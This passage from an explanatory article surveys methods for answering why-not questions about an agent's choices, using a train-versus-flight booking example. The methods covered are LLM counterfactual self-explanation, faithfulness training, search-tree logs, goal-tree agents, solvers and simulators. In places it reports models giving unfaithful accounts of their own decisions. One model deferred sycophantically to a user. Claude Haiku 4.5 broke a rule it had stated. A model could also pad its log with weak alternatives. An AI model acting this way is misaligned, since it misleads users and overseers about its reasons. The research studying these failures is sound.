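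Much of that larger gain wasn't specific to the model. Reasoning from Llama-3-8B improved predictions of its own answers by 24.0 points and of the other two models' answers by 18.2 on average. The reasoning probably helped mainly by supplying information from the passage. This is still useful to a user, as an agent's note of the fare and arrival time would be, but it reveals little about why this agent preferred the train.

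Nearly all these experiments concern one answer to one question, with no tools or later steps. An explanation that predicts whether a model will say yes to the next question may not help predict what the agent would book after the flight.

### What would have changed the decision

The user can turn her question around and ask what would have had to be different for the agent to take the flight. Suppose the agent answers with a lower fare. For an agent that follows its scoring rule, with fares in whole numbers, the possible answers include these:

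| "I would have taken the flight if the fare had been ..." | Flight's score | Train's score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 195 | 300 | True, but the fare is far lower than it needed to be |
| 204 | 299 | 300 | True, and the smallest change that works |
| 208 | 303 | 300 | False, because the agent would still take the train |

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, call such an answer valid if the change would really reverse the model's choice, and minimal if no smaller change would. They tested seven models, including o3, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, on three simple prediction tasks, such as whether a person of a given age and education earned more than $50,000. Each task had few enough possible inputs that the researchers could test the model on all of them and find exactly where its answer changed. They then asked the model to alter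 an input so that its answer would flip, and tested the altered input in a new conversation.

Without further instructions, the models usually gave valid answers that were far from minimal. On the income task, 97% of answers were valid on average. On the house-price task, when o3 needed an example of a house worth more than $1.5 million, it often returned the largest one available, with 10,000 square feet and the maximum number of floors, bedrooms and bathrooms. That is as uninformative as an agent telling the user it would have chosen to fly if the flight were free. When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, average validity on the income task fell to 36%. Across all the models and tasks, only 14.9% of answers to that request were exactly minimal.

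The researchers ruled out some simple explanations. When they reworded the task, 91.4% of Llama-3.3-70B's invalid answers stayed invalid under all 50 versions of the prompt. The reasoning models could also pick the closest of four candidates at least 98% of the time, so they understood what a small change was. The researchers read 30 samples of DeepSeek-R1 70B's reasoning, which suggest a different cause. The model wrote about the decision as though another system had made it, without considering what its own answer would have been. Instructing it to predict its own answer raised validity only from 21.4% to 23.3%. The researchers point out that ordinary training doesn't reward a model for predicting its own behavior.

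These models are older than today's, but the researchers saw no clear link between a model's general ability and its results. The tasks had only two to four features, fewer than a real trip has. An agent's statement that it would have flown "if the fare had been a little lower" therefore deserves little trust until somebody has changed the fare and asked again. Even a valid answer would cover only the agent's choice, not how the trip would have gone with the flight.

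### Training models to explain themselves

If models are bad at this because nobody trains them for it, training might help. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, reward a model for reasoning that lets another model predict its answers. In the main version, they run the model on a question with and without an added cue, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours one answer. A second model, the simulator, reads the model's reasoning from the run with the cue and predicts its answer without the cue. If the prediction is wrong, the model rewrites its reasoning to state the cue's role, up to ten times, until the simulator is right. Training then favours the reasoning that led to a correct prediction and discourages the rest.

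In one example, a woman asks whether she was wrong to eat the last donut, which her husband had been saving for the morning, and says she doesn't think so. Before training, gpt-oss-120b agreed with her without mentioning that her opinion had influenced its answer. After training, it wrote that most people would disapprove, but that it would adjust its response to her view, so its answer was no. It still deferred to her because the method rewards the model for disclosing an influence but doesn't remove the influence.

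Hase and Potts's score combines how often the simulator spotted a cue that had changed the answer with how often it correctly ruled out a cue that hadn't. Training raised this score by 31 to 48 points on four datasets. On one of them, the simulator went from catching 12% of influential cues to catching 87%, with false alarms below 3%. An operator who can't train the model can get part of the benefit from a prompt that describes the test, although training beat the best prompt by 25 points on the larger Qwen3 model. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) uses a similar reward, under which an explanation should mention an inserted detail if and only if that detail changed the decision.

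The gains are smaller when the questions are more like those a user would ask. Hase and Potts gained only about 2 points when they used varied follow-up questions instead of cues, and on two of the four datasets the improvement came from the answers becoming more predictable, not from better reasoning. They trained separately for cues and for follow-up questions, and training for one did not help with the other.

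The method also worked poorly for cues against an answer, such as a comment in the prompt that marks one option as incorrect. The combined score rose from 53% to 57% for these, compared with 34% to 72% for cues in favour. This matters for why-not questions, because the user wants to know what counted against the flight. The artificial comments in these tests are very different from a late arrival time, so the weakness may not carry over to an agent's ordinary reasons. Until somebody tests that, an operator shouldn't assume that a model trained to report cues in favour of its answer will also report its reasons for rejecting an option.

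## Answering from a record of what the agent considered

The program around an agent can look up the flight in a record the agent made while choosing, instead of having the model write a new reply. The methods come from older systems, including planners that search a tree of options and agents whose goals and plans programmers wrote into an explicit tree.

### Looking up the alternative in a search tree

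Monte Carlo tree search is a planning method that builds a tree in which each node is a situation and each branch is an action available there. It repeatedly follows a path to its end, simulates what might happen from there, and adds the result to a running average for each action on the path. It returns most often to the actions with the best averages, and after many rounds it recommends the one that has done best.

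The finished tree shows how many simulations each action received and how they turned out. An, Baier and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling MCTS Explainability for Sequential Planning Through Computation Tree Logic*, use such trees to answer questions from dispatchers of a transport service in which passengers book trips and share vehicles. The planner assigns each new passenger to a vehicle, and a dispatcher may want to know why it didn't choose a closer one. The system answers in four steps:

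1. The dispatcher fills in the blanks of a ready-made question with the passenger and the other vehicle, which identifies an action and so a node in the tree.
2. A program turns the question into formulas of computation tree logic, a notation for statements about branching futures. AG(occupancy ≤ capacity), for example, means that the vehicle is never overfull in any state on any path from that node.
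3. The program checks the hard constraints. If the tree shows no violation, it goes on to efficiency, such as whether the vehicle would pick up and drop off the passenger on time.
4. It puts the results into ready-made sentences, with the share of simulated futures that break a condition and by how much.

In one sample answer, the recommended vehicle scores 192 and the alternative scores 35 because the recommended vehicle can serve more trips and is more punctual.

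The search runs few simulations of actions whose early results are poor, so the average for a foil may depend on only a handful. The dispatcher can ask to hear more about the other vehicle, and the program then resumes the search from that vehicle's node. In another sample answer, the program simulates 74 more futures, finds that the passenger would arrive about 33 minutes too early in 84% of them, and keeps its recommendation. The new simulations improve the estimate of the outcome, but they don't record why the planner passed over the foil, because the program ran them after the planner had chosen. If they showed that the other vehicle was better, the correct answer to "why not?" would be that the planner had stopped simulating that choice too soon.

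Suppose a planner of this kind had booked the trip and simulated only 12 futures in which it takes the flight. Eight of them score 305. The other four include a needless hotel room, which raises the cost to 435 and the score to 485. The average is 365, so the flight looks far worse than the train, which scores 300. If the program then runs 108 more simulations and only two include the hotel, the average falls to 314. That is still above 305, the best outcome under the foil, because the average includes the simulations in which the planner booked the hotel.

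The right formula for the flight is EG(cost ≤ 400), which requires only that some path stays within the budget, because the branches after the flight are the agent's own choices. AG(cost ≤ 400) requires every path to stay within the budget. It fails because some simulated futures cost 435, and the user would again hear that the flight exceeds the budget. Checking every future makes sense for a shared vehicle, where much of the branching comes from passengers' requests.

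### Logic templates and language models

An and colleagues had 82 people rate the written answers and two baselines, a map of the vehicles and a drawing of the search tree, in five scenarios. The written answers got higher ratings for being understandable, satisfying and complete, and for helping people judge how reliable the planner was. But neither baseline explained anything in words, and the study didn't test whether the answers were correct or led to better decisions. Participants asked more why-not questions in the scenarios with more vehicles.

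The templates' main drawback is that an expert has to rewrite them for each new problem. *Towards Explaining Monte-Carlo Tree Search by Using Its Enhancements* (2025) also uses rules and templates, to comment on moves in games. In *Combining LLMs with Logic-Based Framework to Explain MCTS* (2025), An, Wang and colleagues let users ask questions in their own words. A language model sorts each question into one of 26 types and translates it into logic. On 620 questions, this raised Llama 3.1's score for factual consistency from 26% to 68%. The question types and the logic still have to suit the problem.

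*Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Lu, Bahavarnia and colleagues, 2026) does not use the logic. A language model identifies the question's type and the state, action or path it concerns. A rule-based step, which still involves a person, checks whether the saved tree contains enough evidence and, if not, has the planner search further from the relevant node. The model then writes the answer from the visit counts, average values and risks in the tree. In the 2024 system the dispatcher had to request more search, whereas this system detects when more is needed.

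Lu and colleagues wrote only 21 questions for their evaluation, about FrozenLake, a game in which an agent crosses slippery ice without falling into holes. The model identified the right state in 20 cases but the right action in only 15. This kind of error is serious for a why-not question because the user gets real figures about an alternative she didn't ask about. The ready-made questions avoid it by having the dispatcher select the vehicle. The rule-based step was right about all 21 questions, but the researchers didn't test the additional search separately.

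They checked only whether the final answers mentioned the right evidence, and 15 of the 21 passed every check. In one example, the user asks why the agent chose left. The answer correctly reports that left had the best average value, −0.733 over 363 visits, and compares it with down and right. It doesn't mention up, so a user who had expected that move wouldn't learn why the agent rejected it.

The 2024 and 2026 evaluations measured such different things that they don't show which system explains better. For a question about one alternative, combining the systems seems safest. The user would pick the alternative from a list, a program would retrieve the figures, and the language model would only put those figures into sentences.

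### Agents with explicit goals and plans

*Why Bad Coffee?*, by Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues, describes the algorithm that turns the coffee agent's tree of goals into explanations. Jo, an academic visiting another university, wants coffee and has three options. The kitchen has bad free coffee but requires a staff card. Ann, a colleague, has good free coffee if she is in her office. The shop has very good coffee, but Jo needs money to buy it. The tree contains these conditions, the steps for each option, and Jo's preferences about quality, price and distance. The program also logs each action.

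To explain why Jo went to the shop, the algorithm works down the tree from the goal of getting coffee. At each choice on the way to the action, it collects

- the condition that made the chosen option available (Jo had money);
- the conditions that ruled out other options (Ann was out);
- the preference for the chosen option over the others that were available (better coffee than in the kitchen);
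- any option that Jo had already tried without success.

It then adds the goals the action served, the conditions it needed and any later step it prepared for. If Jo had first gone to Ann's office and not found her there, the answer would include the failed attempt.

Winikoff later added the foil, which filters this list. When the agent fetches its own staff card, the full explanation has six parts: it wanted kitchen coffee, a staff card was available, it had its own card, Ann was out, it preferred its own card to a colleague's, and it preferred the kitchen to the shop. If the user asks why it didn't fetch a colleague's card, the algorithm finds the lowest choice in the tree that leads to both cards and drops everything above it, leaving the two reasons for choosing between the cards. If the user asks why the agent didn't set off for the shop, the choice is at the top of the tree, so all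 six parts remain, including Ann's absence, which has nothing to do with the shop.

The filter usually shortens long explanations. In 1,000 randomly generated trees, the median contrastive answer stayed about the same length once the full explanation had more than ten parts. Winikoff also tested the answers on 104 people, who read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone. Those who saw contrastive answers trusted the systems more than those who saw full ones, with medians of 3.5 against 3.0 for the robot and 3.67 against 3.17 for the drone, on a five-point scale. Their preferences were mixed. In one scenario, the question is why the robot flipped a pancake with a spatula instead of tossing it, and the contrastive answer is only that it has a spatula. Given that alternative, the filter removed the fact that the first side was ready, which participants may have wanted to know.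 Winikoff and Sidorenko, in *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*, likewise found that explanations with a single factor are too short, and that people particularly liked explanations that included preferences.

None of these studies had to test whether the explanations gave the agent's real reasons, because the algorithm reads those reasons from the tree that controls the agent.

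### Finding what blocked the alternative

In *Ex-Plan*, Davies and Esfandiari use an agent's log to find the condition that ruled out the alternative the user asked about. Their agents are written in AgentSpeak, a programming language in which each plan has a trigger, conditions and steps. The log contains every plan the agent selects, every action it takes and every change to its beliefs, which are entries in a database. In their main example, a household robot orders beer online, and the user asks why it didn't get one from the fridge.

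1. Ex-Plan finds the plan behind the actual action. The plan for ordering requires the robot to be at the fridge and the fridge to contain no beer.
2. It finds the plans that include the foil among their steps. If there are several, it takes the one whose conditions are most like those of the actual plan. The plan for fetching a beer requires the robot to be at the fridge, to have no beer already, and the fridge to contain one.
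3. It subtracts one set of conditions from the other:

   blocking candidates = conditions of the foil's plan − conditions of the actual plan

The remaining conditions are having no beer already, which was true, and beer being available in the fridge, which was false. The method then searches the log backwards for the last event that made the failed condition false. Here, the robot had deleted "beer available in the fridge" from its beliefs after reaching the fridge.

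The answer therefore includes when the foil became impossible, unlike Winikoff's list of factors. But the event Ex-Plan finds may explain little. When a self-driving car turns left instead of right, Ex-Plan finds that the car had deleted its choice to turn right. The user wants to know about the traffic report that caused the deletion, and Ex-Plan can trace the deletion to the report only if the log links the two. Davies and Esfandiari ran Ex-Plan on three short scenarios of their own, without users, so it is unclear how often it would pick the wrong plan for the foil in a larger program.

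They also acknowledge that if the agent could have followed either plan, no failed condition distinguishes the two, and the log can't explain the choice unless the agent recorded why it preferred one. In the trip example, the train and the flight both fit the budget and get the user to the meeting on time. A log of everything the agent did and observed would still lack the reason it chose the train, which is that the flight scored 5 points worse.

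### A log of rejected options

An ordinary language-model agent has neither a search tree nor a programmer's tree of goals, but its operators can make it write down the options it rejects, and why, before it acts. For the trip, the log might contain these entries:

| Option | Figures from | Cost | Arrival | Within limits | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evening train and hotel | Search results | 300 | the evening before | Yes | 300 | Chosen |
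| Morning flight and taxi | Search results, taxi estimated | 255 | 08:50 | Yes | 305 | Rejected: 45 cheaper, but 50 minutes short |
| Coach | Nothing | – | – | – | – | Not looked up |

The surrounding program can block a booking until the log is complete. It can also copy the fares from the search results and calculate the scores itself, so the model only has to propose the options and give its reasons. When the user asks about the flight, the program shows her the row so she can check whether it is the flight she meant. If there is no row, or the row is empty like the one for the coach, the program should tell her that the agent didn't consider the option. Further search can then find an outcome for that option, as it does in the tree planners, but it can't recover the agent's reason because the agent never had one.

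The model writes the log before anyone asks a question, so it can't tailor its reasons to the question as it could in a later explanation. The log still doesn't prove that the stated reason drove the choice. In Wang's poker study, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote down a rule and then broke it. Here, a program could catch that kind of mismatch by flagging any booking that doesn't have the lowest score in the log, but it wouldn't catch a model that lists obviously bad alternatives to make its favourite look good. Having to list alternatives may also change what the agent chooses, probably for the better, but then the log doesn't quite show how the agent would choose without it.

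All this is inferred from the older systems. None of the studies in this section tested such a log on a language-model agent or compared answers based on the log with the model's answers without it.

### When the record contains a mistake

A record shows why the agent passed over the foil at the time, but not whether that was the right choice. If the household robot's camera missed a bottle of beer behind the milk, Ex-Plan would correctly report that the robot had no beer in its beliefs, even though there was one in the fridge. Similarly, the search tree with 12 simulations would correctly show an average of 365 for a flight that could score 305.

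The same can happen with the log of the trip if the model fills in the flight's cost itself and includes the hotel by mistake. The user can spot the hotel if the log lists each item, but if it contains only the total, she can't tell whether 435 is the price of flying or an error. To find out, somebody would have to work out the cheapest trip that includes the flight.

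## Re-solving the plan with the alternative required

A solver can find the cheapest trip that includes the flight by planning the trip again with that flight required. A solver is a program that takes a problem stated as variables, constraints and a score, and searches for values that satisfy every constraint and give the best score. If no values satisfy every constraint, many solvers can prove it. The language model translates the user's question into a constraint and puts the solver's result into a sentence, so it doesn't have to judge the flight itself.

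### The trip as a formal problem

The trip has five variables. Four of them, *train*, *flight*, *hotel* and *taxi*, are each 1 if the user pays for that item and 0 if she doesn't. The fifth is her arrival time.

| Rule | Constraint |
|---|---|
| She travels one way or the other | train + flight = 1 |
| The evening train requires a hotel | hotel ≥ train |
| The airport requires a taxi | taxi ≥ flight |
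| The trip stays within the budget | 120 train + 180 hotel + 210 flight + 45 taxi ≤ 400 |
| The flight gets her to the venue at 08:50 | if flight = 1, arrival ≥ 08:50 |
| She arrives before the meeting | arrival ≤ start of the meeting |

The solver minimises a score, which is the cost plus 1 for every minute after 08:00. With these constraints it returns the train and the hotel, which cost 300 and score 300. To answer the user's question, the program adds the foil constraint flight = 1 and solves again. The solver sets *train* to 0, adds the taxi, and leaves out the hotel because nothing now requires it. This plan costs 255 and scores 305. The agent can then tell the user that the flight would save 45 but use up 50 minutes of her two-hour margin, so its score is 5 worse.

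If a missing minute instead counts for 0.8, the flight scores 255 + 40 = 295 in the same model and now beats the train. An agent that booked the train under that rule made a mistake, and the correct answer to the user is that it should have booked the flight.

Adding a constraint can only remove plans from the choice, so when lower scores are better,

best score with the foil ≥ best score without it

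If the foil scores better than the agent's plan, the agent's plan was not the best. The program should therefore also solve the problem without requiring the foil. Otherwise the foil can look good only because the agent planned badly.

### From a question to a second plan

Krarup and colleagues built this procedure around an automated planner. It has five stages:

1. The system takes in the planning problem, the current plan and the user's question, which she puts together from a menu of question types and actions.
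2. It turns the question into a constraint and writes the constraint into the problem.
3. The planner that made the original plan solves the changed problem. The result is the hypothetical plan.
4. Another program checks the hypothetical plan against the original problem.
5. The screen shows both plans side by side with their costs, and colours mark the actions that are new, missing or at a different time.

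The user can then question either plan, which adds a new constraint to any earlier ones. With a language-model agent, the model would replace the menu in the first stage.

In the warehouse example, a user asks why Tom doesn't load the second pallet, which is on shelf 6. The planning problem consists of facts, actions and a goal. Each action has conditions that must hold before it and effects that make facts true or false. For example, a robot can load a pallet if it is at the same shelf and isn't already carrying one, and the effect is that the pallet is on the robot. The goal is to have the first pallet on shelf 6 and the second on shelf 1, and it doesn't matter which robot moves them. The system makes three changes:

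- It adds a new kind of fact, has_done_load(robot, pallet, shelf), which is false at the start.
- It gives the loading action one more effect, which makes the matching fact true. No action makes it false again.
- It adds has_done_load(Tom, pallet 2, shelf 6) to the goal.

Only Tom loading that pallet from that shelf can make the new fact true, so every plan that reaches the new goal includes that action. The planner needs no changes. To forbid an action, the system creates a fact that is true at the start, makes the action delete it, and adds it to the goal.

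The hypothetical plan takes about 3.5 time units longer because Tom drives back to shelf 6 to fetch the pallet and blocks the shelf until time 19. Jerry, who is bringing the other pallet there, has to wait at shelf 5. The system displays the two timetables, but the user has to work out this explanation from them.

To test whether the constraints slow the planner down, Krarup and colleagues randomly generated 840 questions about 12 benchmark problems, such as running lifts or scheduling a space station crew's days. The planner had three minutes per question, or six for one hard problem. On each problem, the median question added less than four seconds to the time the planner needed for its first plan. For 86 questions, the planner found no plan in time but didn't prove that none existed, so an agent shouldn't call such an alternative impossible.

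On the harder problems, many hypothetical plans were better than the originals. The largest improvement shortened a plan of 256.2 time units by 84.8, although the questions were random. The planner only has time to search some of the possible plans, and a constraint can steer it away from bad ones. The comparison is therefore between the best plans found in the same time, which may not be the best possible.

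In the second user study, 20 people questioned the warehouse plan. Ten saw the highlighted differences and the costs, and the other ten saw only the two plans side by side. Median satisfaction was 4.0 out of 5 in the first group and 3.0 in the second. The study measured how satisfied people felt, not whether they understood the plan. Some people in the first group still wanted the logic behind an action, or an explanation written as a sentence.

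### When no plan contains the alternative

Krarup and colleagues don't explain why a hypothetical problem has no solution. Suppose the user's meeting starts at 08:30. The train still works, but no plan satisfies flight = 1. If the agent reports only that no such plan exists, the user can't tell whether she needs more money or a later meeting.

A minimal infeasible subset answers this. It is a set of constraints that cannot all hold together, though they can once any one of them is dropped. Chen, Constante-Flores and Li (2023), in *Diagnosing Infeasible Optimization Problems Using Large Language Models*, describe a simple way to find one, the deletion filter. It drops each constraint in turn. If the problem is still infeasible, that constraint wasn't needed for the conflict and stays out. If the problem becomes feasible, the constraint goes back in. One pass through the list is enough. For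 the trip, the pass goes like this:

| Constraint dropped | Does a plan now exist? | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| One way or the other | No | Leave out |
| The train requires a hotel | No | Leave out |
| The airport requires a taxi | No | Leave out |
| Budget of 400 | No | Leave out |
| The flight gets her there at 08:50 | Yes | Put back |
| Arrival by 08:30 | Yes | Put back |
| She takes the flight | Yes, by train | Put back |

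Three constraints remain, and any two are compatible. The agent can tell the user that the flight gets her to the venue at 08:50, but the meeting starts at 08:30. The budget isn't one of the three, so the agent's original explanation would be wrong here too.

How useful the answer is depends on how finely the model divides the problem. If the model had separate constraints for the landing at 08:00 and the 50-minute taxi ride, the subset would include both, and the user could see that a 30-minute ride would resolve the conflict.

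A minimal infeasible subset may also leave out some obstacles. Suppose the fare is 260 and the budget 300. The train and hotel just fit the budget, but the flight and taxi cost 305, so the flight is both too late and too expensive. If the filter tries the constraints in the order above, it reports only the arrival time, and in the reverse order only the budget. After the first report, the user moves the meeting to 10:00, asks again and only then learns that she can't afford the flight. To avoid this, the program can apply the suggested change and solve again before it replies.

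A solver can instead look for the smallest change that removes the conflict. Chen, Constante-Flores and Li add a variable to each adjustable limit for the amount by which it is relaxed, and the solver minimises the total. With the original fare and budget, and only the start of the meeting adjustable, the smallest change is to start the meeting 20 minutes later, at 08:50. This makes the flight possible, but the two-hour margin then starts at 06:50, so the flight is 120 minutes short and scores 375. The agent would still book the train, which scores 300.

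### Both outcomes in a satellite scheduler

*Why Not?* (Khan, 2026) covers possible and impossible alternatives in a scheduler for satellites that photograph the Earth. To fulfil an order, a satellite must pass over the target with enough free storage and later pass over a ground station to transmit the data. When an operator asks why an order is not in the schedule, the program forces the order in and solves again.

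If the forced problem is infeasible, the program finds a minimal infeasible subset with a deletion filter. Each constraint carries a label, such as "storage" or "downlink", so that the program can name the obstacle in the operator's terms. If the forced problem is feasible, the program lists the orders that drop out of the schedule and reports

loss = value of the best schedule − value of the best schedule with the order forced in

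In the trip example, the flight would displace the train and the hotel at a loss of 5.

To keep the list of displaced orders short, the program leaves out any order that could stay in the schedule alongside the forced one, even if keeping it would lower the schedule's value. Suppose the best schedule with the forced order drops two others and loses 10, and keeping one of those two would raise the loss to 30. The program would report one displaced order and a loss of 10, although no schedule has both.

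Khan tested the method on one small, purpose-built problem with ten orders, three satellites and one ground station, on Svalbard. Two of the satellites never pass over Svalbard, and the third is short of storage. The scheduler accepted one order, rejected two because others were worth more, and couldn't fit in the remaining seven. The explanations for those seven contained 15 constraints in total. The constraints in each explanation could not all be satisfied together, and removing any one of them would have resolved that conflict. Khan then relaxed the obstacles in each explanation and solved again, and all seven orders became possible.

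For comparison, Khan wrote a baseline that inspects the finished schedule, as earlier tools for explaining satellite schedules do. For each rejected order, it finds the imaging opportunity with the fewest obstacles and reports those obstacles. Storage alone blocked two of the seven orders, but the baseline also reported the missing ground contact as a cause, so an operator might have paid for another ground station to no effect. Three other orders could have used either kind of satellite, but the missing contact blocked one kind and storage blocked the other. The baseline reported only the missing contact for these orders, although more storage would also have helped.

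The deletion filter guarantees the 15 out of 15 result if the code is correct, so that result is less impressive than it looks. The comparison with the baseline is more informative, but Khan, the paper's only author, wrote both methods, designed the problem and used the solver's explanations as the correct answers. Khan also works for a company, Serana AI. The correctness figures cover only the seven impossible orders, so they don't measure how well the program explains the two orders left out in favor of more valuable ones, which is the situation of the user asking about the flight. The method took under half a second for all seven explanations, which is fast enough for small schedules, but it took 11.3 seconds per explanation with 200 orders.

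### When a language model writes the constraint

In the trip example, flight = 1 is easy to write. In a model with hundreds of variables, the language model has to find the right ones and express the user's alternative in terms of them. Chen, Constante-Flores and colleagues (2025), in *OptiChat*, measured how often this works. OptiChat is a chat system for people who use an optimisation model that somebody else built. If a user asks why the plan doesn't include at least a steam boiler or a furnace, a language model writes code that adds

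boiler + furnace ≥ 1

and a solver runs the model again. In this example, the cost rises from $0.673 million to $1.329 million.

The researchers tested OptiChat on 172 question-answer pairs about 24 optimisation models. The questions and answers were drafted by 29 people with experience in optimisation. A why-not answer counted as right if the new optimal value matched the one in the reference answer. A wrong constraint can also produce the right value. In the trip example, "take the flight" and "don't book a hotel" both give 305, because the train requires a hotel. The researchers therefore also checked the constraints behind the passing answers by hand.

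| Model | Why-not questions right | All questions right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.2% | 62.8% |
| GPT-4o | 54.1% | 83.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 62.2% | 84.3% |
| o3 | 78.4% | 88.9% |

Why-not questions were the hardest type for the three stronger models. For the other types, such as asking for a value in the plan or the effect of a changed parameter, the model only has to choose a ready-made function and fill in its arguments. A user's alternative can be anything, so the researchers wrote no ready-made function for why-not questions. Without the ready-made functions, GPT-4.1's accuracy on questions about why a model is infeasible fell from 89.7% to zero. The researchers also tested removing the plain-language descriptions of the variables that OptiChat prepares in advance. This lowered o3's why-not accuracy to 70.3% and left GPT-4.1's unchanged. The percentages imply 37 why-not questions,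 so o3's drop amounts to three questions and could easily be chance.

All four models are old, and o3's lead suggests that newer ones would do better. But o3's errors were also harder to notice. Logic errors made up 65% of its mistakes across all question types, compared with 21.9% for GPT-4.1. In a logic error, the code runs without an error message but represents something other than what the user meant, so she gets an exact figure that answers the wrong question.

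OptiChat's own instructions seem to contain such an error. One of the two worked examples for the code-writing model asks why production cost shouldn't be larger than transportation cost. The foil is a larger production cost, but the sample code requires production cost to be no larger, which the original plan already satisfies. The solver would return the original value, and the user would conclude that the alternative would add no cost. Checking that the agent's original plan violates the foil constraint catches this mistake, because a constraint that the plan already satisfies doesn't describe an alternative.

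Fixed patterns also reduce the risk. *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces* (2026) translates questions into two kinds of constraint, using a course timetable as its example. "Why is Programming Fundamentals not planned at semester 4?" becomes a constraint that puts the course in that semester. A question about why a course is in a given semester becomes a constraint that keeps it out of that semester.

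The language model can also go wrong when it explains the result. In another of OptiChat's examples, a user asks why a company shouldn't build just one recovery centre. The solver finds that no plan works with fewer than two, and OptiChat adds that a single centre "might not have sufficient capacity". The sample code for why-not questions prints only that the model has no solution, so this reason was probably a guess. Under Khan's rule, the wording may rephrase what the solver proved but must not add claims. OptiChat could have followed this rule by computing a minimal infeasible subset for the forced problem, as it does for models that are infeasible from the start.

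### Travel planning with and without a solver

In *Large Language Models Can Solve Real-World Planning Rigorously with Formal Verification Tools*, Hao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had language models translate whole travel requests for a solver, using requests from TravelPlanner, a benchmark of trips within the United States. The model first wrote out the steps for stating a request formally, then turned each step into code that looked up flights and hotels and passed the constraints to the solver.

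With a solver, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus each produced a plan that met every constraint for 93.3% of 180 requests. Planning directly with all the necessary information, GPT-4 did so for 4.4% and o1-preview, then the strongest reasoning model, for 10.0%. On a further 1,000 requests, Claude 3 Opus with the solver reached 93.9%. The researchers first had to prepare worked examples of the translation, and they describe formulating such a problem from scratch as time-consuming. The solver averaged about 38 seconds per request.

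They also tested requests that couldn't be met, which is closer to answering a why-not question. The solver returned the conflicting constraints, and the language model looked up other options and suggested a change. A simulated user with one fixed preference, such as the budget, accepted or refused, for up to ten rounds. This produced a workable plan in an average of 78.6% of cases for 39 international trips and 85.0% for 12 altered TravelPlanner requests. Without the solver, the figures were 25.2% and 25.0%, but the model had only one attempt, so part of the gap comes from the extra rounds. A fairer comparison kept the solver but withheld the conflicting constraints from the model. The figures were then 63.7% and 80%, so telling the model which constraints conflicted raised the success rate by about 15 points on the larger set.

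The gap between solvers and language models has probably narrowed since then, but current agents still make mistakes a solver would prevent. TREK, the benchmark that Qi and colleagues published in 2026, checks whether travellers can get from place to place in time. The weakest agent failed this check on 93.8% of tasks, and the best on 13.3%. GPT-5.6 passed each check on at least 86.7% of the tasks where that check applied, except the one on travellers' unstated needs. A solver can't help with unstated needs, because it uses only what somebody has written into the problem. *TripScore* (2025) likewise describes solvers as good with rigid rules but poor with vague intentions.

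*Trip+* (2026), a benchmark in which travellers change their requests as they go, found that agents often lose track of what the user wanted earlier. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the best at this, scoring 0.77 out of 1. If a user asks several why-not questions in a row, an agent that forgets a condition would compare the alternative under the wrong rules, whereas a formal model keeps every condition until somebody removes it.

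### True of the model

The solver's answer is only as accurate as the figures in the model. The 305 for the flight assumes a 50-minute taxi ride. If the ride takes 45 minutes, the flight ties with the train, and if it takes 40, the flight is better by 5. Solving again with other values shows this, and an agent that reports "5 worse" should also report that a taxi ride five minutes shorter would produce a tie. Options missing from the model are harder to notice. If the model doesn't include the 07:10 flight from the earlier example, the answer to a question about "any flight" will be 305 instead of 302, and it will wrongly give the late arrival as the reason.

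Checks against the model don't detect such errors. In Khan's test, all the explanations were correct for the scheduling model, but they would have passed the same test if a satellite had more free storage than the model assumed. The fourth stage of Krarup and colleagues' procedure has the same limitation, since it checks that the hypothetical plan is valid in the original problem. It catches a faulty constraint that lets through an invalid plan, but not one that describes an alternative the user didn't mean. This is another reason to confirm the foil with her first.

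If a solver also made the original plan, the difference in score is close to the actual reason for the choice, apart from the limits of the solver's search. If a language model chose the train, the difference can only justify the choice, not show why the model made it.

In either case, the solver reports the best outcome under the foil, which the agent itself might not reach.

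## Predicting the alternative in a simulator or a model

A simulator can run through the rest of the trip after the flight without touching the real booking site. Under the foil, the result estimates the agent's own outcome if the agent chooses the later actions in the simulator, or the best possible outcome if a planner makes the best choice at every step.

### A language model that questions a simulator

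Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*, describe AXIS, a system that explains the behaviour of simulated self-driving cars. In one scenario, vehicle 1 cuts in front of vehicle 0 and slows down to turn right, and vehicle 0 moves to the left lane. A user asks why vehicle 0 changed lanes. AXIS then works as follows:

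1. A program turns the vehicles' recorded positions, speeds and manoeuvres into text and gives it to a language model with the question.
2. The language model writes one query to the simulator.
3. The simulator goes to the moment named in the query, makes the change and runs the traffic to the end. The other vehicles react as their own planning programs dictate.
4. The program turns the result into text, including a score for the vehicle the user asked about, and the language model writes a provisional explanation.
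5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat for up to ten rounds. The language model can stop sooner, and most of the models tested did, after about five.
6. The language model receives the whole history and writes the final answer.

It can send four kinds of query. The trip equivalents are only approximate.

| Query | What the simulator does | Equivalent for the trip |
|---|---|---|
| What-if | Makes a vehicle carry out a manoeuvre from a given moment | The agent buys the flight |
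| Remove | Runs the scenario without one of the vehicles | The evening train doesn't run |
| Add | Puts in another vehicle with a start and a destination | There is another flight |
| What | Reports what a vehicle was doing at a given moment | The fare when the agent chose |

A what-if query about vehicle 0 tests the foil and shows that vehicle 0 has to slow down if it stays in its lane. A remove query tests a cause and shows that vehicle 0 stays in its lane when vehicle 1 is absent, so the lane change was a response to vehicle 1. An explanation written with DeepSeek-V3 included both kinds of finding. Given the same scenario without a simulator, GPT-4.1 incorrectly wrote that vehicle 1 had moved ahead and created space.

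The language model chooses the queries, so it may never test the alternative the user asked about. For a why-not question, it would be safer for the program to send that alternative as the first what-if query and let the language model choose the later ones.

The method needs a simulator. In an earlier version of the paper from 2025, Gyevnár and colleagues require only that the simulator can force an agent's action and then continue from any state. The driving simulator already contained the vehicles' planning programs, so its roll-outs, the simulated runs that follow a change, also predicted how vehicle 0 would behave after the forced manoeuvre. A simulator for the trip would need to include the timetable, the fares, the traffic and the language-model agent itself.

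### What the driving study found

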